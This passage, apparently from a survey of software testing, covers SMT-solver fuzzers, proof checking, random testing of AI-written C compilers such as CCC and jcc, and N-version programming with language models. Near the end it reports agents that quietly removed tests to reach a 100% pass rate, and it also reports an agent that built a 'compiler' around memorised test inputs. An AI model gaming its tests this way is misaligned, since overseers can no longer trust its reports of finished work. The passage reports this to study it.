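The tool based on this method, YinYang, ran from July to October 2019 and generated about 800 million formulas. Winterer and colleagues reported 57 bugs, of which developers confirmed 45 and fixed 41. Of the confirmed bugs, 29 were soundness bugs, 24 in Z3 and 5 in CVC4. Eight of the Z3 soundness bugs were present in a version released three years earlier. To check whether the new variable mattered, they joined the original seeds for 50 reported bugs without it, and only five of the bugs reappeared.

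YinYang once generated an unsatisfiable string formula for which both solvers answered "sat". Reducing it led to a separate bug report for each solver, and CVC4's developers traced their bug to the conversion of an empty string to an integer. A tester comparing the two solvers' answers to the original formula would have seen no problem. Yang and colleagues, who compared checksums instead of yes/no answers, never saw unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. Comparison might still have exposed both solver bugs through other formulas on which only one solver failed.

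Semantic fusion still relies on comparing solvers to label its seeds. The tester has to know whether each seed is satisfiable, and Winterer and colleagues classified their 75,097 seeds by running Z3 and checking its answers with CVC4. If both solvers had been wrong about a seed, YinYang would have reported any correct answer to a formula built from it as a bug, and investigating that report would probably have revealed the mistake.

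STORM, by Mansur, Christakis and colleagues (2020), also produces formulas with a known answer. It breaks a seed into small conditions and combines them into new formulas that a known solution satisfies. For example, if x = 7, then x > 6 is true and x < 4 is false, so "x > 6 and not x < 4" must be satisfiable. According to the comparison in the OpFuzz paper, STORM found 27 bugs in Z3, 21 of them soundness bugs, but none in CVC4. Its formulas are always satisfiable, so they can reveal a wrong "unsat" but not a wrong "sat".

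Later work relaxed the restrictions on how a tester may change a formula. DIVER, which Jongwook Kim, Sunbeom So and Hakjoo Oh presented in 2023, makes much freer random changes while keeping track of the right answer. It found 25 bugs in cvc5, Z3 and dReal. A tester can't easily compare dReal's specialised features with those of other solvers.

### Why such a simple method worked

YinYang can detect errors that two solvers share, but OpFuzz found over six times as many soundness bugs. The campaigns aren't directly comparable, because OpFuzz ran three times as long, with about four times as many seeds and a wider range of theories and options. Still, the results suggest that in 2020 most soundness bugs could be found by trying the right formulas, without an elaborate oracle.

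OpFuzz could be so short partly because SMT-LIB has no equivalent of C's undefined behaviour. Any well-typed formula has a definite answer, even if it divides by zero, so OpFuzz needs none of Csmith's safeguards. Both solvers also read the same files, so OpFuzz doesn't have to translate anything.

The seeds also mattered, because they came from program verification and many other uses and so already contained the kinds of structure that lead a solver into its more complicated code. Like Csmith, OpFuzz added little new coverage. In an experiment with 1,000 seeds, it raised Z3's line coverage from 33.2% to 33.5%, and the gain for CVC4 was just as small. But when Winterer and colleagues compared logs of the solvers' internal steps, the logs differed more and more from the original formula's as the changes accumulated. The new formulas ran mostly the same code with different values and in a different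 order.

Falcon writes its formulas from scratch, without seeds. It found 40 bugs that needed no extra options, compared with 489 for OpFuzz. This suggests that seeds matter, but it is not conclusive, because Falcon ran for half as long and spent much of its effort on the options.

How quickly developers fixed bugs also affected the bug totals, as it had with Csmith. The OpFuzz team sorted the formulas that produced wrong answers into groups by theory, reported one from each group, and retested the rest after each fix.

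Finally, OpFuzz benefited from being early. Few people had fuzzed these solvers thoroughly outside the theory of strings, so common bugs were still there to find. Bug totals later fell, as the following table shows.

| Tool | How it detects wrong answers | Testing period | Confirmed bugs | Soundness bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YinYang | Answer known in advance | July to October 2019 | 45 | 29 |
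| OpFuzz | Another solver | September 2019 to September 2020 | 819 | 184 |
| Falcon | Other settings of the same solver | March to August 2020 | 518 | 104, including invalid models |
| TypeFuzz | Another solver | January to September 2021 | 189 | 73 |

The periods overlap, so once one group had reported a bug, it no longer counted as new for the others. The decline therefore reflects both better solvers and competition among testers.

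### Once4All

Solvers keep gaining features, and fuzzers written for older theories don't test them. For example, cvc5 supports sets, bags and sequences, partly through extensions that other solvers lack and that its documentation describes only informally. A language model can read this documentation and write formulas directly, but about half the formulas from earlier tools of this kind were invalid, and calling a model for every test is expensive.

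*Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) uses a language model only to prepare the fuzzer. GPT-4 reads the documentation for a theory, summarises its grammar and writes a Python program that generates conditions in that theory. Once4All then generates 20 sample conditions and checks whether at least one solver can read each one. If any fail, it sends the error messages back to the model, which corrects the program. It repeats this for up to ten rounds and keeps the best version.

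After that, testing runs without the model. Once4All takes a seed from about 3,700 formulas that had triggered solver bugs, removes some of its conditions and fills the gaps with newly generated ones. One seed, for example, required T = 0 or T < 1. Once4All kept the "or" but replaced the first condition with one on the remainder of T divided by 3 and the second with a test for an empty string. A formula of this kind crashed cvc5.

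Keeping the seed's structure can matter even when that structure seems irrelevant. In another cvc5 bug, the faulty code handled reversing a sequence, but the formula that triggered it also began with "there exists an integer f", although f appeared nowhere else. Without this phrase, cvc5 processed the formula differently and the bug did not occur.

When one solver answers "sat" and another answers "unsat", Once4All substitutes the first solver's solution into the formula. If the formula is true for those values, the "unsat" answer is wrong. This check often identifies the faulty solver without a majority vote. For features that only one solver supports, Once4All compares different versions of that solver, which can miss old bugs that produce the same wrong answer in every version compared.

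Sun and colleagues tested about ten million formulas and found 727 that triggered bugs, which they narrowed down to 45 reports. Developers confirmed 43 of the bugs and had fixed 40 when the paper appeared. Eleven involved new or solver-specific theories that the older fuzzers could not test. Most of the bugs existed only in the solvers' development versions, so testing caught them before a release. One developer replied that they had introduced the reported bug in their last patch. But three bugs in Z3 were more than six years old, and all the earlier fuzzing campaigns had missed them.

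Of the 45 reports, 35 concerned crashes and only four concerned soundness bugs, where the solver gives a wrong answer. There may be so few wrong answers because years of fuzzing have made the solvers' established parts more reliable. Wrong answers in new features may also have been missed, since they are hard to detect when no other solver can process the formula. Sun and colleagues' results are consistent with both explanations.

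### Checking a proof of "unsat"

A solver can make an "unsat" answer checkable by writing out a proof. For the two conditions at the start of this section, x > 6 and x < 4, a proof could consist of these steps:

1. The formula states that x > 6.
2. It also states that 4 > x.
3. Adding the two inequalities gives x + 4 > 6 + x.
4. Subtracting x from both sides gives 4 > 6, which is false.

A separate program, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. It doesn't have to find the proof, so it can be far simpler than the solver. In 2020, Z3 had more than 436,000 lines of code and CVC4 more than 238,000. Most of that code decides what to try next or makes the search faster. A mistake in that code can't produce a false "unsat" that passes the check if the checker is correct and its rules are sound.

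SMT-LIB has a command for requesting proofs, and both Z3 and cvc5 can produce them for many kinds of formula. A tester can check an "unsat" answer by checking its proof, just as they can check a "sat" answer by substituting the solution into the formula. Neither check needs a second solver, and both can expose a wrong answer that every solver gives. A rejected proof doesn't necessarily mean the answer is wrong, because the solver may have reached the right answer but recorded the steps incorrectly.

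A proof guarantees less if the checker accepts some of its steps on trust. Many of the bugs that OpFuzz exposed were in the rewriters. If a solver records a rewriting step without justifying it and the checker accepts it anyway, a mistake like Z3's treatment of three-input "bvxnor" can still get through. The checker's rules can also be wrong. CVC4's developers assumed that squaring the square root of x always gives x, and a checker with the same rule would have accepted the false "unsat" for negative x. CompCert had a similar problem because its proof, though correct, relied on an incomplete description of the processor.

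Proofs also take time to produce and check, and they don't help with crashes or "unknown" answers. Fuzzing is still useful for finding these, and for testing the code that produces the proofs. When Falcon's reports reached Z3's developers in 2020, one developer wrote that one benefit was that "proof objects are getting scrutinized".

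## An AI-written C compiler under the same tests, 2026

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 AI agents wrote a C compiler from scratch in two weeks. Each agent was a copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 that edited files and ran commands in a loop, without human help. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the account on 5 February 2026 (Willison, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). Within a month, people had tested the compiler with Csmith and YARPGen, the generators that had exposed hundreds of bugs in GCC and LLVM.

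### Building with GCC as the reference

The agents shared one code repository, and no agent was in charge. Each claimed a task by adding a small text file, so that two agents would not do the same work. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. The compiler, known as CCC (Claude's C Compiler), could build a Linux kernel that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled SQLite, PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests.

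Carlini put most of the effort into the tests, because agents with faulty tests will solve the wrong problem. While a test suite still had many separate failures, each agent could work on a different one. The kernel was harder to divide up, because every agent ran into the same bug, repaired it and overwrote the others' repairs. Carlini therefore wrote a test program that used GCC as a reference:

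1. GCC compiles most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and CCC compiles the rest.
2. If the kernel works, the problem isn't in the files that CCC compiled.
3. If the kernel fails, the test program compiles some of those files with GCC instead and tries again, which narrows down the set of suspects.

If CCC miscompiles one of 1,000 files and each attempt rules out half of the remaining files, about ten attempts will find it. Choosing files at random gave the agents different files to work on, so they could fix different bugs at the same time. Some pairs of files failed only when combined, and finding those pairs required delta debugging, the method behind most test-case reducers.

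The test checks only whether the whole kernel works, on the assumption that GCC compiled its files correctly. GCC doesn't provide a correct output to compare each file against. A miscompilation can therefore go undetected if the faulty code doesn't run during the check, or if it goes wrong only for unusual values.

### What random programs found

Regehr (2026) recounts a report on CCC's GitHub page that listed 14 miscompilations in 101 Csmith programs and 5 in 101 YARPGen programs. The worst LLVM version that Yang and colleagues tested miscompiled 7.5% of its Csmith programs, and GCC 4.5.0 miscompiled about 0.005%. CCC's rate of 14% on Csmith programs is clearly very high, even though the sample was small and the settings may have differed.

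The results made Regehr curious, so he ran YARPGen and CCC in a loop. Whenever CCC miscompiled a program, he shortened the program with C-Vise, a version of C-Reduce written largely in Python. He then asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair CCC and add a test for the bug. For guidance, Codex had only the short program and two good compilers, GCC and LLVM, to compare with.

After 11 fixes, Regehr ran about 200,000 YARPGen tests overnight and found no miscompilations. He then did the same with about 200,000 Csmith tests and found none. At the rate in the GitHub report, the Csmith run would have produced about 28,000 miscompilations. All the fixes came from YARPGen failures, so the clean Csmith run is good evidence that Codex had corrected general mistakes and not just made particular test programs pass.

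### One miscompiled program

The following program does the same calculation as one that Regehr obtained by reduction:

```c
#include <stdio.h>

unsigned a = 3357492005;
unsigned long long seed = 0;

int main(void)
{
    int b = a / (long)3;
    seed ^= b;
    printf("%llu\n", seed);
    return 0;
}
```

On this machine, an int has 32 bits and a long has 64. The division combines an unsigned int with a long, so C first converts both to a common type. It uses the signed type if that type can hold every value of the unsigned one. A 64-bit long can hold every 32-bit unsigned number, so C converts `a` to a long with the value 3,357,492,005. Dividing by 3 and dropping the remainder gives 1,119,164,001, which the program should print.

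The largest signed 32-bit number is 2,147,483,647, so `a` doesn't fit in a signed int. A compiler that treated the 32 bits of `a` as a signed number would get −937,475,291. The quotient would then be −312,491,763, so the program would print 18446744073397059853.

Regehr doesn't give CCC's wrong output for this program or say which of the 11 fixes corrected it. The closest match in Codex's descriptions is a fix to division by constants. Division is slow, so compilers often multiply by a suitable number and shift the result instead. To divide by 3, a program can multiply by 1,431,655,766 and discard the lowest 32 bits. This gives the correct quotient for every number from 0 to 2,147,483,647, but for `a` it gives 1,119,164,002, which is one too many. CCC had marked many unsigned 32-bit values as fitting in a signed 32-bit integer, so it could choose a shortcut like this one where it wasn't valid.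 Both errors break the rule that an unsigned int keeps its full value when converted to a long.

Half of all unsigned 32-bit numbers are too large for a signed int, so a generator that picks numbers at random tests this rule constantly. Ordinary programs mostly use small numbers, which probably explains how CCC could compile a kernel and a database despite the bug.

### The 11 fixes

Codex's descriptions place the faults as follows.

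| Part of CCC | Fixes | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisations that replace 64-bit operations with narrower ones | 4 | Dropping a conversion that changes the sign, or allowing a shift too large for the narrower type |
| Other optimisations | 3 | The division shortcut; ignoring conversions when working out a branch condition; merging a comparison with a branch after the register had changed |
| Translation into the intermediate representation | 2 | Using the width in which CCC stored a value instead of its C type |
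| Constant expressions | 1 | Negating an unsigned constant as if it were signed |
| x86 code generation | 1 | Leaving the upper half of a register unchanged when an unsigned value becomes signed |

Ten of the 11 fixes concern the width or sign of integers, and the other concerns the merged comparison and branch. Regehr thinks most of the bugs are mistakes a programmer would make by writing a C compiler without reading the standard closely. He doesn't believe his group ever found a bug like this in GCC, though the group found perhaps one or two in Clang when that compiler was new.

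Most of the bugs that random testers find in mature compilers are in the optimisers, and they are still finding them. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a fuzzer, written with Codex in January 2026, that led to five fixes in a single LLVM optimisation pass.

By Codex's account, though, seven of CCC's 11 faults were also in optimisation passes. They differ from the bugs in human-written compilers more in kind than in location. The GCC bug that Orion exposed appeared only when one optimisation moved a subtraction and a later one misinterpreted the result. CCC's narrowing passes produced errors on their own because they failed to keep track of a sign. Human experts sometimes make this kind of mistake too, as in the LLVM bug with 0 and −3 and the six bugs in CompCert's front end.

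The number of bugs is less certain than the number of fixes. Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, mentions 34 miscompilation bugs in CCC but doesn't explain how they relate to the 11 fixes. Some of the fixes included other changes, so they may have removed more than 11 bugs. This article was published on 26 March, more than three weeks after the first, and he or others may also have found more bugs later, with other settings. Only 11 of the bugs have published fixes and descriptions.

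### A reference without a generator

In the later article, Regehr argues that CCC wouldn't have had these bugs if the agents had used Csmith and YARPGen during development. His experiment supports this, since Codex could repair each bug once it had a short failing program. The agents could use GCC as a reference, but they had no source of unusual valid programs for comparing the two compilers.

*Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* describes hand-written tests of Claude's C Compiler (CCC) and GCC, covering features such as memory layout, recursion, macros and function pointers. The programs printed the same results with both compilers, including every digit in a floating-point test with infinities and negative zero. The main differences were in efficiency. For example, CCC kept a message from a block of code that could never run, while GCC removed it.

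CCC could have been much harder to repair, because a compiler shaped by a fixed set of tests might fail on any other program. *SpecBench (2026)*, a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, reports an extreme case, a 2,900-line "compiler" that an agent had built around a table of memorised test inputs.

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, suspected a milder form of this in CCC. He points to design choices that seem aimed at passing tests, and predicts that CCC won't work well beyond its test suite (Lattner, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). Regehr's experiment counts against the strong version of this prediction, because 11 local repairs, with no change to the design, were enough for the part of C that the two generators cover.

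### A repair that went wrong

Codex's repairs impressed Regehr, who had expected clumsy patches. He didn't study the repaired code, so his judgement rests on the tests. One repair went badly wrong because reduction had left undefined behaviour in the test program and Codex tried to fix CCC anyway. Regehr noticed and discarded the work.

Regehr and colleagues had met the same problem with test-case reduction in 2012. A compiler developer can reject such a report, but a coding agent told to remove the difference may alter correct code until its output matches whatever GCC produced. Automated repair therefore needs a reliable check for undefined behaviour before the agent sees the program, especially if nobody reads the repairs.

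### What two clean nights leave open

If 200,000 random tests reveal no failures, the failure rate on programs of that kind is probably below 1 in 67,000, at 95% confidence. A bug that affects one program in a million had only an 18% chance of appearing. At the rate Yang and colleagues measured, GCC 4.5.0 would have miscompiled about 11 programs in the same number of tests. The repaired CCC did better on this measure, but that doesn't make it the better compiler, because it optimises very little and so has few of the elaborate transformations in which GCC's bugs mostly occur.

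Even with all its optimisations on, CCC produces less efficient code than GCC does with none. Derek Jones, who has written several industrial compiler front ends, gives one reason in *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (Shape of Code, 2026). CCC contains code for finding repeated calculations and doing them only once, but in a few tests the compiled programs still repeated them. Comparing outputs can't reveal this, because repeating a calculation doesn't change what the program prints. Regehr suggests giving agents a second check, such as the number of instructions a compiled program executes, with GCC's unoptimised code as the baseline.

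The clean runs also tested only part of CCC. Regehr used the first version of YARPGen, not the later one that Livinskii and colleagues built to test loop optimisations. He expects CCC to contain more basic bugs in parts of C that neither generator covers. CCC has separate code for ARM and RISC-V processors, and he doesn't report testing it.

### Programs that a compiler should reject

Csmith and YARPGen produce only valid programs, so they don't test how CCC treats invalid ones. Jones tried examples from his book on the C standard and found that CCC handled many rarely used features, including complex numbers and odd cases in the preprocessor. But it often accepted programs that the standard requires a compiler to report as errors, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole structures or declare two variables with the same name in the same scope. According to the documentation for CCC's parser,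 it does no type checking during parsing. Jones thought it would be more accurate to say that CCC does no type checking at all.

Jones attributes this to the training data, since published source code almost always compiles and so rarely contains such errors. The way the agents worked could explain it equally well, because the kernel, SQLite and the other projects are valid programs, which a compiler can build without rejecting anything. Missing checks in TLS libraries had gone unnoticed for a similar reason. Jones points to a freely available set of tests for the standard's 80 constraint clauses, which a developer could add to CCC's test suite. If agents with those tests still couldn't get CCC to reject invalid programs, that would favour Jones's explanation.

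### A training corpus that contains GCC

Carlini calls CCC a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access while writing it, but they could still draw on what Claude had learned in training. Lattner considers the code of LLVM and GCC "clearly part of the training set" and writes that Claude in effect translated large parts of it into Rust. CCC's intermediate representation uses LLVM terms such as GetElementPtr. Lattner also reports that others have pointed out standard headers and utility code that strongly resemble existing files. Jones suspected copying too, but searched for a selection of CCC's comments and found no matches. This is weak evidence against copying, because a translation into another language could easily have new comments.

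CCC is therefore not independent of GCC, even if Claude copied nothing word for word. GCC was probably in Claude's training data, and the agents then used GCC to decide whether their work was right.

For testing CCC, this dependence mattered little at first. Suppose GCC miscompiles 5 Csmith programs in 100,000 and CCC inherited every one of those bugs. CCC miscompiled about 14,000 in 100,000, so comparing it with GCC would have missed at most 5 of those failures. The overlap c, the share of CCC's failures in which GCC gives the same wrong answer, would then be less than 0.04%. After the repairs, if CCC's remaining failures are as rare as GCC's, c could be anything up to 100%, and comparing the two compilers wouldn't reveal its value. YARPGen's own predictions could help, because they don't rely on GCC.

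The calculation also covers only the kind of code Csmith generates. Linux was written for GCC, so a compiler that must build it may need to copy GCC's behaviour even where GCC departs from the standard. CCC would therefore be a poor choice of second compiler for finding bugs in GCC.

Codex's training data may also explain part of its success at repair. Regehr notes that the data contains many C compilers, and that language models are good at transferring ideas from one programming language to another.

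### Later AI-written compilers

Testers have since applied random testing to at least two other AI-written compilers, though neither was written by the strongest models of 2026. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes jcc, a C compiler of about 220,000 lines of Rust that agents based on DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote in 123 hours. Using the model cost $44.38, about 1/450 of the bill for CCC. The agents had instructions not to translate code directly from Clang or LLVM.

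This time Csmith was part of development, with Clang as the reference. Of the first 100 programs, jcc compiled 61 correctly, failed to compile 29 and miscompiled 6. The other 4 ran out of time under both compilers. The miscompilations came from mistakes with bit-fields and packed structures, and the compile errors came from register allocation. After repairs, 93 programs passed and 7 ran out of time under both compilers. A later version gave the same results.

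Huang and colleagues used the same 100 programs each time, so they tested jcc on programs the agents had already used to repair it. Regehr's runs used new programs and are much stronger evidence. Even if the 93 passes had been on new programs, jcc's failure rate could still have been about 3%.

The same group's work on a different AI-written compiler shows another weakness of fixed tests, which is that agents can remove them. The group told the agents to reach a 100% pass rate and to leave out Csmith, which wasn't installed. One team of agents passed all 1,820 tests on its final list, but the list had originally contained 1,870. Some of the 50 removals were reasonable, such as tests for a different processor, but others were not obviously reasonable, including 31 tests that checked a hash of the output. Regehr had seen language models leave out inconvenient benchmarks in his own work. A test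 generator makes such omissions harder, provided that someone other than the agents chooses the programs.

The test runner had faults too. It initially reported that 275 programs compiled but failed when run. Of these, 190 had run correctly, but the runner had mishandled a line break at the end of the expected output.

Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, tested Axon, a compiler for its own small language. Claude wrote the compiler under a developer's supervision, along with proofs that its main translation steps are correct. Like CompCert's proofs, these rely on a formal description of the processor. Rinard's system generated random sequences of machine instructions, computed their results from the description, and compared those results with a real processor's.

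Of the first 8,200 sequences, 82% exposed a defect. After a coding agent made five repairs, the next 4,600 passed. In one defect, which closely resembled a CompCert bug from 2011, Axon put a number into an instruction where it did not fit, and the assembler rejected the result. Another defect was in the description itself, which compared floating-point numbers as if their bits were signed integers and so reversed the order of negative ones.

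Rinard also tested Axon's optimisations with a generator in the style of Csmith. Each optimisation has to supply a certificate, a proof that it preserved the program's meaning, and Axon discards the change if a verified checker rejects the proof. A faulty optimisation therefore makes the compiled program slower rather than incorrect, so Rinard checked for rejected certificates. The agent needed 13 repairs before eight consecutive half-hour rounds passed without a rejection. In seven of the 13, the checker had been too strict, and the agent had to extend the checker's correctness proof as well as its code. Rinard then rearranged the variables in the generated programs, which exposed one more rejection. Adding and deleting code that never runs, as Orion and its successors do, exposed none.

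## Whether AI-written versions fail independently

CCC depends too much on GCC to be a good check on it, but a developer could have AI systems write several versions of a program and compare them with each other. Extra versions have become cheap: agents wrote the compiler jcc for $44 in model fees. The value of the comparison depends on the overlap c, the share of one version's failures in which another gives the same wrong answer.

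Several groups have built tools on this idea. *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (Pasareanu and three co-authors, 2025) presents EnsLLM, which collects programs from several language models, looks for inputs on which two of the programs behave differently, and selects one program by a vote. In *Galápagos*, Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite 30 existing C functions and kept the 234 variants that a checker could prove equivalent to the originals. These variants protect against compiler bugs, since different source code is less likely to trigger the same miscompilation. But they all repeat any mistake in the original function, so comparing them can't reveal it.

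### The Launch Interceptor again

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues gave coding agents the task that Knight and Leveson had given 27 students in 1986. The five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) used 23 language models in total and wrote one program for each of the 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language (Python, Rust or Pascal). The agents received the original specification, fifteen worked examples and the function for comparing decimal numbers, but no hints about which algorithms to use.

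As in 1986, each program had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 did. In the other 21 attempts, 12 agents did not deliver the required program, 5 programs crashed and 4 gave a wrong result. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared the 241 true-or-false values from each program with those from a reference program, which had passed 82 separate tests.

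Twenty-seven of the 48 AI-written programs never failed, compared with 6 of the students' 27. The AI-written programs failed an average of 387.44 times each, about half the students' average, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Derek Jones, who had tested CCC's error checking, cautions in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* against concluding that AI systems write more reliable programs than people. Later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment with students.

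Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson's test gives z = 29.20, far above the 2.58 that Ron and colleagues required to reject independence. Jones also calculated the expected and observed numbers of coincident failures for each language.

| Programs | Expected (Ron and colleagues) | Observed | Expected (Jones) | Observed |
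|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 115.36 | 429 | | |
| 18 in Python | 23.97 | 419 | 57 | 424 |
| 17 in Rust | 4.91 | 419 | 6 | 424 |
| 13 in Pascal | 2.70 | 419 | 6 | 426 |

The two sets of figures differ slightly, but both rule out independence. Jones adds that the statistical test is inaccurate for very rare failures, which doesn't matter here because the gap is so large.

For all 48 programs, the observed number is 3.7 times the expected one, whereas in 1986 it was about ten times. The lower ratio doesn't mean that the agents' failures were less correlated, because the test counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or twenty. The worst program also raises the expected number. It failed so often that its failures would have coincided with other programs' failures about 85 times by chance, which accounts for most of the expected 115.

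### Eighteen programs with the same fault

The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

| Pairs in which both programs had failures | Number | Failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | 64 | 40 (63%) |
| Different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) |
| Same agent | 52 | 34 (65%) |
| Different agents | 158 | 87 (55%) |

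Changing the language or the agent made an exact match only slightly less likely. The published counts give 121 exact matches among 21 programs, which is possible only if 16 programs had identical failures and a separate pair matched each other. The 16 must be eight Rust programs, four in Python and four in Pascal. The majority-vote numbers below fit if two more programs failed on all the inputs that those 16 failed on, as well as on others of their own. So 18 of the 48 programs apparently failed on the same 419 inputs, and the separate pair both failed on the other 10.

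Most of the failures came from two of the fifteen conditions, both of which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05. If the given radius is 3, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't.

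Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a rarer problem with angles well. The specification doesn't define whether a program should measure the angle at a point on the inside or the outside, and so whether to compare it with a limit just below or just above 180 degrees. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the supplied comparison function allows for rounding in proportion to the size of the numbers, so the two methods can give different results very close to the limit. Some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason.

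The circle conditions are different because they may be hard to implement but aren't ambiguous. Whether three points fit inside a circle has only one right answer, so a clearer specification might not have prevented the mistake. Eckhardt and Lee's model of hard and easy inputs describes the mistake better. Nearly all the inputs were easy for every agent, but three in eight programs failed on 419 inputs in a million.

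### What a vote of three gained

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted how often each group's majority vote would fail. Groups of three averaged 130.99 failures, compared with 387.44 for single programs. There were no failures in 11,844 of the groups (68%), compared with 56% of single programs. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

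The gain is much smaller than independent failures would have given. If three programs fail independently with probabilities a, b and c, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is at most ab + ac + bc. Averaged over all the groups, this is at most 3 × 0.00038744² × 48/47, or about 0.46 failures per million inputs. (This bound is calculated from the published average, with the factor 48/47 because no program is paired with itself.) The observed average is at least 280 times as high.

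Much of the gain also came from outvoting one bad program. Without the program that failed 10,469 times, the average for single programs would be 173. If that program was one of the 18, as the counts suggest, the average for groups of three would be about 123, so voting would have removed less than a third of the failures. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three failed one-eighteenth as often as single programs.

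Voting did so little because a group of three fails on all 419 inputs if it contains at least two of the 18 programs, and almost no other group ever fails. A random group of three has a 31% chance of containing that many. In a random group of five, the chance that the 18 programs form a majority is still 27%, so adding versions hardly helps.

Suppose a tester compares one of the 18 programs that have the fault with another program chosen at random from the remaining 47. Thirty of these don't have the fault, so there is a 64% chance that the comparison can expose all 419 failures. With three other programs, the chance is 96%. Finding the first discrepancy would take about 2,400 random inputs on average. The acceptance test used only 200, and a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing it.

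None of the 11 accepted programs written with Codex ever failed, so any of them would have been better than the average group of three. But a developer would have had to know this beforehand, and Ron and colleagues knew it only because they had a reference program.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification can't show whether such a large shared fault is typical. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for earlier models. Twelve models wrote programs for each problem in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust with three styles of prompt, five times for each combination, for a total of about 200,000 programs. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests. The models included GPT-OSS 120B,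 DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, but none of the most powerful ones of 2026.

The study scored each pair of programs by comparing the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If there are T tests, and the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of them, the expected overlap is F₁F₂/T. Suppose one program fails 3 of 10 tests and another fails 4. By chance, they would share 1.2 failures on average. If they actually share 3, the overlap is 2.4 standard deviations above its expected value, so the pair's score is 2.4. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce. This method allows for the quality of the programs, because two bad programs get a high score only if they fail the same tests.

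On ordinary inputs, the average score was 2.04 out of a maximum of 3 with ten tests, and about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average rose to 3.39 and the share of such pairs to 72%. Part of the increase in the score comes from the larger number of tests, because each problem had about 20 edge cases, which raises the maximum to about 4.4.

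The calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard, so differences in difficulty also raise the scores, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Nogueira and colleagues analysed the edge cases separately to reduce this effect, but some of it must remain. A high score therefore shows that redundancy will help less than it would if the versions failed independently, but not that the models copied a mistake from the same source.

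Majority voting raised average reliability (the probability of passing every test for a problem) only slightly, from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Nogueira and colleagues calculated that these gains were 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have given, which implies that independence would have raised reliability to roughly 0.93 with three versions and 0.95 with five.

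The best single model, GPT-OSS, was also more reliable than any combination. Its reliability was 0.98, while the strongest pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. A developer with one clearly better model may therefore gain more from using it alone than from voting. For testing, a weaker second model can still be useful, because it only has to be right on some of the inputs where the stronger one is wrong.

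### One misunderstanding, many failure patterns

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs for 15 of the problems. In one problem, the task was to decide whether values on a grid were connected. 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions instead of looking at where the values were.

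Nogueira and colleagues consider this diversity an illusion, because the programs share a wrong idea. It still helps differential testing, however. Programs that apply the same wrong idea in different ways fail on different inputs, and each difference gives the tester a chance to find the mistake. The forgotten straight-line case in Knight and Leveson's experiment also made programs fail on different inputs.

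On other problems, the programs failed on exactly the same tests. In one, many programs used a slow method that took too long on large inputs, although a direct formula existed. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault. Such failures count fully against a voting system, but they wouldn't mislead a tester, who can see that a program has crashed or run out of time even if every other version does the same.

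### Models, languages and people

Changing the model helps most in producing versions that fail differently. For groups of three versions, Nogueira and colleagues measured the following shares of the gain that independent failures would have given.

| What the versions have in common or vary | All the same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

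Asking a model to be unconventional barely made its programs more diverse. Changing the programming language helped a little more, although Python programs tended to fail in the same ways as each other.

Jones (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, suggested that models trained mainly on texts from different cultures, such as Chinese and American models, might share fewer mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues' results give this little support. The pair with the least correlated failures was GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both American (0.80), while Claude 3 Haiku and the Chinese model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 were among the most correlated (2.40). Model strength seems to matter more than origin, because weaker models tend to make the same simple mistakes. Martyn (2026), replying to Jones, warned that several models may resemble people who were all taught in much the same way. He wanted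 more research before anyone used the technique in safety applications.

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) report a much larger benefit from mixing languages. They collected thousands of programs that 14 models wrote for three contest problems, and programs that people had submitted to a contest website before AI-written code became common. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed the same test, which is close to what matters in differential testing.

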